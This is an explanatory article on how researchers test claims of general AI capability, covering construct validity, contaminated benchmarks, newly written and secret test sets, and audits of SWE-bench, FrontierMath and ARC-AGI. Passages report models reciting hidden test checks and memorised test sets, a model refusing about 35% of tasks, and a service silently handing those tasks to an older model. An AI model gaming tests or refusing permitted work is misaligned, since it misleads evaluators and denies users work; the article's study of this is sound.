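# Testing claims of general capability in AI: fresh and secret tasks, learning speed, long projects, calibration and adversarial tests

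## What a claim of general capability says, and why one score cannot carry it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. A system reads each problem, writes a short answer, and gets a point if the answer matches the key exactly. Most systems tested this way today are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can then answer questions, write code and operate other software.

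General capability is ability that carries over to many kinds of task, including kinds for which nobody prepared the system. The debate over whether artificial general intelligence has arrived is largely about whether systems have this ability, and much of the evidence comes from test scores. But a model without general capability can also score well if it was trained on the questions, practised for that kind of test, guessed well, or found a shortcut that the test's makers missed. Researchers have developed test designs to address each of these problems, from newly written questions to deliberate searches for failure.

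### From a score to a claim

Suppose a benchmark has 200 arithmetic word problems, each with two answers to choose from, and a model gets 180 of them right. "The model scored 90% on this test" reports that result. "The model can do arithmetic word problems" also covers problems that are not on the test, and "The model is generally capable" covers tasks that have nothing to do with arithmetic. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement theorist Michael Kane says that more ambitious claims need more support but also tend to be more useful. People keep making such claims because they want a model for more than those 200 problems.

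Even generalizing from the test to other arithmetic problems involves some uncertainty. If the 200 problems are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200} \approx 0.021$, so the model's success rate on the whole pool is plausibly between 86% and 94%. Testing more arithmetic problems would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show how well the model does on other kinds of tasks.

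It helps to write down what "everything else" could mean. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, start from an environment of tasks, with a probability distribution $Q$ that fixes how often each task comes up. If $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the model's generality is its expected performance:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

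A benchmark instead gives the average over a fixed subset of tasks, and the two values agree only if the subset represents the environment. Someone also has to choose $Q$, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that two systems with the same mean may behave quite differently, one failing only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They therefore sort tasks by difficulty and measure generality directly, as the reciprocal of how widely a system's successes spread along that scale. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond gets a higher value than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10, so this measure reflects how predictable a system is but not how strong it is. Neither formula accounts for whether the system had practised the tasks beforehand, which matters a great deal for predicting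 what it will do outside $Q$.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. Anxiety and intelligence can't be measured directly, so it is hard to show that a test measures them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the answer that most later work builds on or argues with. It defines a "construct" as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to show up in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

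Their example is a made-up test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) If the claim is only that X predicts sweating, that correlation is enough. If the claim is that X measures proneness to anxiety, it is not enough, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. So the researcher collects more evidence. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

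Two parts of this reasoning apply to AI. First, a construct gets its meaning from a web of expected relations to other things, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, and we have more reason to trust a test when we observe those relations. Second, successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence than many similar ones, because a rival explanation would have to account for all of them. Later theorists took a sentence from the paper as a starting point: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

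Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) centres on the idea that validity belongs to the meaning people give to test scores, not to the test itself. The same 200 arithmetic problems might be good evidence about arithmetic and poor evidence about reasoning. Messick described two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may cover too little of the construct, or the scores may also reflect something irrelevant to it. Irrelevant influences can raise scores, as when a test-taker already knows the passage in a reading test, or lower them, as when a history exam has needlessly difficult wording. Kane turned the theory into a procedure in which an evaluator writes out every inference and assumption between the answers and the conclusion, then checks whether each one is plausible.

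All this may not transfer to machines. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that when people hear "reasoning", they also assume the other traits they associate with a human who reasons well, such as broad knowledge and a good memory. In a language model those traits may not occur together. He wants researchers to set out the expected web of relations before they build the benchmark, starting from theories of human ability and revising them where models turn out to differ. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom makes a stricter demand, that the attribute must really exist and must cause the test results. Freiesleben thinks this asks too much for language models, since studies of their inner workings have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of Paris. Under either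 account, a researcher still has to address the rival explanations of a score.

### Six other ways to get 90%

The most obvious rival explanation is that the model remembered the answers, because somebody posted the 200 problems online with their solutions and the page ended up in its training text. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a system's training data. A model can also piece together an answer from similar questions it has seen, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". The remedy is to write new problems of the same kind and difficulty, since a model that was recalling answers should do worse on them.

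Testing a model on new problems will not show whether its developer knew what kind of problems to expect and trained the model on them. Suppose no question leaked, but the company generated 100,000 practice problems about trains, prices and ages, each with two answers to choose from. The model would then do well on new problems of the same kind but might do badly on arithmetic that looks different. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same issue with coached pupils. They argue that a test stays valid if coaching also improves schoolwork, but not if it improves only test-taking. Secret tasks address this because developers cannot train a model for a kind of task they have never seen.

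A third model can do arithmetic, including secret problems, because its training contained millions of examples. Given a newly invented operation, defined in two lines, it might need thousands of examples to learn what a schoolchild could pick up from three. Its 90% score accurately measures its arithmetic but not its ability to learn. Tests of learning speed measure how performance rises with experience of an unfamiliar task. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on learning speed.

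Task length also matters. If each problem takes three steps and the model gets 90% of problems right, it gets each step right about 96.5% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and any error ruins the answer. At that rate it would finish a 100-step project without a mistake about 3% of the time ($0.9^{100/3} \approx 0.03$). A model that notices and repairs its own errors would do far better. The short test cannot show whether the model does this, so researchers set long projects.

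Guessing can inflate a score, though it cannot produce 90% by itself here, since coin flips would yield about 100 right answers out of 200. A model that knows 160 answers and flips a coin on the other 40 will get about 180 right, so it will score about 90% while knowing only 80% of the answers. Asking the model how sure it is of each answer can reveal the guessing. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, and such a model would state about 50% confidence on those 40 questions.

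The last rival explanation is that the model uses a shortcut. Perhaps the people who wrote the wrong answers tended to pick untidy numbers, and the model has learned to choose the rounder of the two answers. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who appeared to do sums by tapping his hoof. A board of experts examined him in 1904 and found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood where the horse could not see his face. Hans was reading faces to know when to stop tapping. Pfungst's experiments were adversarial tests in the modern sense, because he looked for conditions that would make Hans fail. The equivalent test for the arithmetic benchmark would use problems whose rounder answer is wrong.

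Of these rival explanations, memory, guessing and shortcuts undermine the claim that the model can do arithmetic, while stored skill and competence limited to short steps undermine only the claim of general capability. Preparation falls in between, since the practised skill may be real but narrow. No single remedy is enough, because a model could pass a test made of new, secret problems and still learn slowly or fail on long projects.

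### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this checking benchmark makers do. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an automatic screen with a small language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts in the field sorted those by hand and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts answered the same list of questions about each one.

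Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so in most cases a reader cannot tell a real difference from luck in the choice of questions. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

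These percentages are somewhat uncertain. One main reviewer coded each paper, and when two people independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential. Still, 16.0% is so low that moderate coding errors would hardly change the conclusion.

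Bean and colleagues also give a reason why benchmark scores may mislead even when developers are honest. When a whole field tries to raise its scores on one popular benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that happen to suit that benchmark. The effect resembles contamination, even if no questions leaked.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that almost all studies report only accuracy in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. She lists four missing checks. Consistency is whether the system gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Robustness is whether it copes with changes that would not bother a person. Generalisation is whether it also does well on other tests of the same ability, and mechanism is how it arrives at its answers.

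Work by Mitchell's own group illustrates the last of these. The group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the 70% is dated, but accuracy alone would not have shown the gap. As she acknowledges, a stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model worked, although the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced.

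Researchers usually respond to high scores with a harder test. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. On the invented benchmark, for example, the difference between 198 and 199 correct answers is meaningless. A harder test separates systems again, but all six rival explanations for a high score can apply to the new test too. Mitchell therefore asks for more rigorous methods rather than harder questions.

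### Low scores can mislead too

Babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements to reach it. Psychologists distinguish having an ability (competence) from showing it under the conditions of a test (performance). Mitchell reports a similar case with the grid puzzles. When her group presented them as images, the models did badly, but they sometimes produced the correct rule and then got something as basic as the grid's size wrong.

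Test conditions for a language model include its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. A harness may give the model a calculator or withhold one, keep its earlier notes or delete them, and allow one attempt or several. In the GSM8K paper, the model had a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count as reasoning failures. Bean and colleagues would rather have the benchmark handle the calculation, since otherwise two laboratories can get different scores from the same model. Answer formats can also affect scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review (21.1%) require structured output such as JSON, a strict layout for data, and a model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket may get no credit. They recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting error is not mistaken for a failure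 to solve the problem.

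## Comparing scores on old and newly written questions

If a model scores well because it has memorized the answers, it should do worse on questions that are new to it. Researchers get such questions in three ways. They can write a new version of an old test, using the same procedure that produced the original questions. They can use dated questions, such as contest problems, and keep those that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Or they can set problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to memorize.

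To build a twin of an old test, researchers find out who wrote or picked the old questions and under what instructions, and repeat the process. They check that the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, run the same models on both sets with the same settings, and subtract each model's score on one set from its score on the other.

### The arithmetic of a gap

Suppose a model gets 90% on 1,000 old questions and 86% on 1,000 new ones. Both scores depend partly on which questions happened to be in the set, so the difference has a standard error of

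$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000} + \frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{1000}} \approx 0.0145$$

The gap of 0.04 is about 2.8 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 6 times in 1,000.

With 50 questions in each set, the standard error grows to about 0.065 and the same gap is only 0.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than half the time. Adding only old questions barely helps. With 1,000 old questions and 50 new ones, the gap is still only 0.8 standard errors. It reaches two standard errors at roughly 530 questions in each set.

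This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. A gap of 2.8 standard errors is probably not due to chance, but it could have arisen because the new questions are harder.

### Rebuilding two image tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photos used to test whether a program can name what is in each photo. By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning their programs against the same test photos, which raised the worry that scores no longer reflected real ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set for each collection. They took 2,000 new photos for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions.

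Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. To sort out the possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rates into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, while $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are its error rates on the whole populations of photos from which those sets were drawn. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test photos. The second is the effect of differences between the two populations, for example in difficulty. The third is the effect of chance variation in which photos were drawn for the new set. With 10,000 photos, this is about one percentage point either way, far too little to explain the drop.

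One model's scores can't separate tuning from difficulty, so they compared many models. The ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

By this formula, a model with 90% on the old photos gets about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 95% gets about 88%. The better model's lead grows from 5 points to more than 8. If years of tuning had inflated the scores of later models, their lead should have shrunk on the new photos, which nobody had tuned for. ImageNet showed the same pattern, with a slope of 1.11.

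Recht and colleagues therefore suspected the photos, and tested how much the choice of photos affects accuracy. For each candidate photo, they recorded what fraction of online workers had picked it as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet test when they used the most-picked photos, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the original test's pick rates. Both sets drew correctly labeled photos from the same pool, but average accuracy on them differed by about 14 points.

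This is good evidence that the progress on these tests was real. It explains the drop less well, because the new set with matched pick rates still came out much harder. Its makers had carefully copied the original procedure step by step, and nobody knows why the result was harder. Recht and colleagues also concede that tuning might have lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

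### GSM1k, a twin for a mathematics test

Five years later, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI did the same for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after the checks and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

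"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checks difficulty more thoroughly than most such studies. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones from GSM8K succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is especially useful because it can reveal differences that affect models but that people wouldn't notice.

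Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions in GSM1k than on the older ones in GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new set. The leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed almost no drop. Both sets have more than 1,000 questions, so chance is very unlikely to explain the largest drops.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memory was the cause. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and text from its training usually gets a higher one. They computed the average log-probability per character for the GSM8K test questions,

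$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $c$ is the number of characters and each piece of text $x_i$ is predicted from what comes before it. Models that found the old questions more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would make the link stronger.)

So memorization explains part of the drop, but some models don't fit this explanation. The Llemma models assigned very high probability to the old questions, a few of which were in their training text, yet their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the questions fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it on machine-generated step-by-step solutions, and Zhang and colleagues guess that these conveyed something about GSM8K without including its questions. Developers can also cause a gap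 by picking whichever version of their model scores best on the old test.

A model whose score drops on new questions may still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

### Why a zero gap proves less than it seems to

The near-zero drops of the leading models don't show that GSM8K stayed out of their training text. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

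A zero gap also doesn't rule out practice on the same type of question, which would raise scores on GSM8K and GSM1k alike. A twin can detect training that sticks closely to the old questions, but not training that covers the whole type, because the researchers took care to match the twin to that type.

A newly written matching test also becomes less useful once it is published, because later models may train on its questions. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so testing later models requires another new set.

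### Questions with a date

Researchers can take new questions from sources that already produce them instead of commissioning their own. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems along with their publication dates, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on problems published after the models' cutoff or release dates.

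Scores might fall on later problems simply because those problems are harder. Researchers can check this by comparing models with different training cutoffs, a check that a twin test doesn't allow. If the problems got harder in October, all models should do worse from October on, but if each model's score falls at its own cutoff, difficulty is a poor explanation.

The check requires a sharp drop in each model's scores at its training cutoff, not just higher scores on older tests in general. According to *Hubble* (2025), Li and Flanigan found in 2024 that language models do better on datasets released before their training cutoff than on later ones. Contamination could explain this, but so could difficulty, because dataset makers tend to make new tests harder once models have beaten the old ones.

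*MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics contests for humans, all held in 2025. It reported substantial progress in mathematics and signs that contamination had affected older tests. Both can be true, just as Phi-2 could score lower on new questions and still do arithmetic.

The weakness of contests is that each has few problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on the same platform, lists 30 problems for the 2026 AIME, an American school contest, and 6 for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. If a model solves about 86% of AIME-type problems, its score on 30 of them would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the 4-point gap from the worked example would be too small to detect. Pooling 162 problems brings the error below 3 points, though the problems then vary more in type.

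*SWE-rebench* (2025) automates the collection of new software tasks. Its program gathers bug reports and requested changes, along with the fixes people wrote, from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It compares the tasks' dates with each model's release date and flags any result that includes tasks older than the model. Every model runs in the same harness and attempts the full set five times, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

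These benchmarks need a continuing supply of new questions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, notes that the last public problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark related to LiveCodeBench, date from July to September 2025. A model with a 2026 training cutoff could have trained on all of them. SWE-rebench and a similar project, SWE-bench-Live, still add tasks.

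A new contest problem can closely resemble one from ten years ago. A model can't recall that exact new problem from training, but developers can still train it for the style of problem that contests use.

### Altered tasks and recited tests in 2026

In 2026, Lo and Lo created MaxxBench by altering 89 programming tasks from an existing test called DeepSWE. They changed what the program must do or the code it starts from, then updated the reference solutions and automatic checks to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

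If the two versions of the test were unrelated sets of 89 tasks, with one attempt at each, these drops would be about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because each altered task is paired with its original and the models made several attempts. The drops are therefore hard to explain by luck, but they could arise because the altered tasks are harder, since even a small extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong.

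The models' own output gives more direct evidence. Terminal-Bench is a set of computer tasks with hidden checks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden check uses. While solving tasks normally, it stated rules found only in the hidden checks on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, and a model can sometimes guess a sensible rule, but guessing alone doesn't easily explain the increase between versions.

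*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested base models, which are language models before their developers train them to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question, then wrote out the test questions that followed it, in order and with their answers. In one programming test it reproduced the typo "examble". Counting only complete matches of question and answer, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% and 9.1%.

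The paper then recalculates each score with every recited question marked wrong. Over 20 benchmarks, the ERNIE model's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. This penalizes leaked questions but estimates ability poorly, because it treats the model as unable to solve any problem it had seen. On GSM8K, the model's score falls from 91.2 to 17.2. The GSM1k results suggest that it could probably solve many of those problems without having seen them, and testing it on a new twin benchmark would show how many.

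### Two audits of a software test

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a bug report from a public Python project and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden automated tests check whether it works. The bug reports and the human fixes are publicly available online.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 prompted three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.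 The audit shows that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points that exposure added to their scores.

In the same audit, OpenAI also examined the tests for the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have, such as a particular function name that was not in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

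These percentages refer to the 138 difficult tasks, which are 27.6% of the whole set. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are therefore faulty, plus any among those OpenAI didn't review. If a model needed inside knowledge to pass those 82, it could score at most about 84% without it. The best reported score was already 80.9%. Beyond some point, then, a higher score would be evidence that the model had seen the tasks before. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that isn't specified in the task description.

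OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

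If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so comparing scores on old and new tasks means little until someone has checked both sets.

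### Problems nobody has solved

A model is least likely to have memorized the answer when a problem has no known solution, but answers to such problems are hard to mark. One approach is to pick problems whose solution is an object that a computer can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a collection of these. This approach excludes most open problems, because they need a proof instead.

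*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 conjectures drawn from problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered the hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

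The research organisation Epoch AI published the first results in September 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247.

Astra had solved a third problem in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's true prices, the third solution cost $405. The solution disproved a conjecture Erdős made at 18, which says that if all subsets of $n$ positive whole numbers have different sums, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$.

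Two successes against none is weak evidence for ranking models, because if two models were equally able, both successes would fall to the same one about half the time. Astra's repeated attempts show that its two successes were not flukes. It solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. With larger budgets and varied settings, it solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

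A low score here is weak evidence about a model's ability. Each task requires both a research result and its translation into Lean, which can be enormous, so a model could find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the translation. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

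A success is stronger evidence, though about a narrow field. The model can't have copied the proof, but it may have combined known techniques in a way nobody had tried. Adamczewski and Bloom say experts will need time to judge how new the ideas are. Developers can also train models on Erdős-style problems and on Lean, just as they can on contest mathematics.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. None of the models tested so far had a published cutoff late enough to include these solutions. For later models, Epoch AI suggests removing every problem solved before the cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This avoids testing models on problems whose solutions they may have seen, but it also removes earlier models' successes. A model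 with a cutoff in November 2026 would be tested only on problems that no one, including Astra, had solved by then, so Astra would necessarily score zero on them.

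## Tests whose questions are kept secret

Once a test question is published, AI companies can train their models on it. Testers who keep their questions secret can prevent this and put the same questions to every model for years. But most leading models run only on their makers' computers, so testers have to send their questions to the companies they want to keep them from.

### Who gets to see the questions

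The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of François Chollet's work on intelligence. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles like those Mitchell's group used. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public test tasks. Another 120 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize doesn't publish them but does send them to companies when it tests their models. A further 120 are fully private, and no AI company receives them.

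In a semi-private test, the tester runs a harness that sends each puzzle, with instructions, to the company's server through an API, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. The model answers on that server, which returns the answer for the tester to mark. The company therefore receives the whole question and its own model's answer, but not the official answer or the score. Withholding the official answer does little to protect a grid puzzle, because people find these puzzles easy and an employee could solve them. It protects a research-level physics problem much better.

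ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to store the questions, under what is called a zero-data-retention agreement. It accepts that this isn't completely secure, but takes the risk so it can test new models quickly.

To keep a question set fully private, programs have to run where the questions are stored. Entrants to the 2025 ARC Prize contest submitted programs that ran without internet access, which ruled out GPT, Claude and every other model that outsiders can reach only through an API. ARC Prize therefore can't use its best-protected questions to test the models that most of the debate is about.

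Keeping the questions secret also doesn't establish which version of a model earned a score or how much computing it used. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting on questions that were equally secret.

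### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under new data terms. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' prompts and the model's replies for at least 30 days. The change affects customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic says it logs all access to this data and deletes it after 30 days, unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

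ARC Prize declined to run its semi-private tests on these terms, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

Neither arrangement lets a tester see everything that happens on the server. Under zero retention, ARC Prize has to trust the company to delete the questions. Under 30-day retention, it has to trust the company not to use the questions while they are stored, and there is more time for misuse or a mistake. Anthropic offers some customers their own encryption keys and a record of who has accessed their data. With these, a tester could check who had accessed the questions, but only if it trusted the record.

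ARC Prize seems to have tested Fable 5 in the end. By 21 October 2026, AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified*, a list of scores on a third-party website, gave the model a verified score of 98.5%. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from its hidden test set and official process. The list doesn't show how the two sides resolved the dispute, so Anthropic may have made an exception or ARC Prize may have relaxed its rule. Anthropic's Opus 5 had no such delay, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have applied the 30-day rule to it. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave that model 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

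A company that runs the server also controls which model answers. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The service handed these to an older model, Opus 4.8, partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the reply, so a tester who missed the log would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's answers. The evaluators had to report two sets of results, one for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and one that included Opus 4.8's work.

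### FrontierMath and its sponsor

The main FrontierMath test consists of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch AI has published only a few samples. Unlike the Erdős conjectures, these problems have known answers. Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300 problems when complete, and in July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems.

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath. The contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 and said the model had solved over 25% of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was the sponsor. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and conceded that it should have been more open with its contributors.

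Even a developer that keeps such a promise can still use the problems to pick whichever version of its model scores best.

When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10% on FrontierMath, lower than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had tested an earlier version on a different selection of problems, probably with more computing power. o3's score also fell between preview and release on ARC-AGI-1, where OpenAI had no privileged access to the questions. Changes to the model and its computing budget could therefore explain much of the drop on FrontierMath.

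The better check is to compare a model's scores on the problems OpenAI had with its scores on a held-out set, which consists of test tasks that developers never receive for building or training the model. Of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. In early 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the 28.

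This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the held-out problems may have been easier. Scores from another company's model would help to settle that. If that model also scored 32 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap would be due to difficulty, and there would be no sign that access had helped OpenAI. If it scored 50 points higher on them, OpenAI's smaller gap could mean that access had helped with the other 28 problems.

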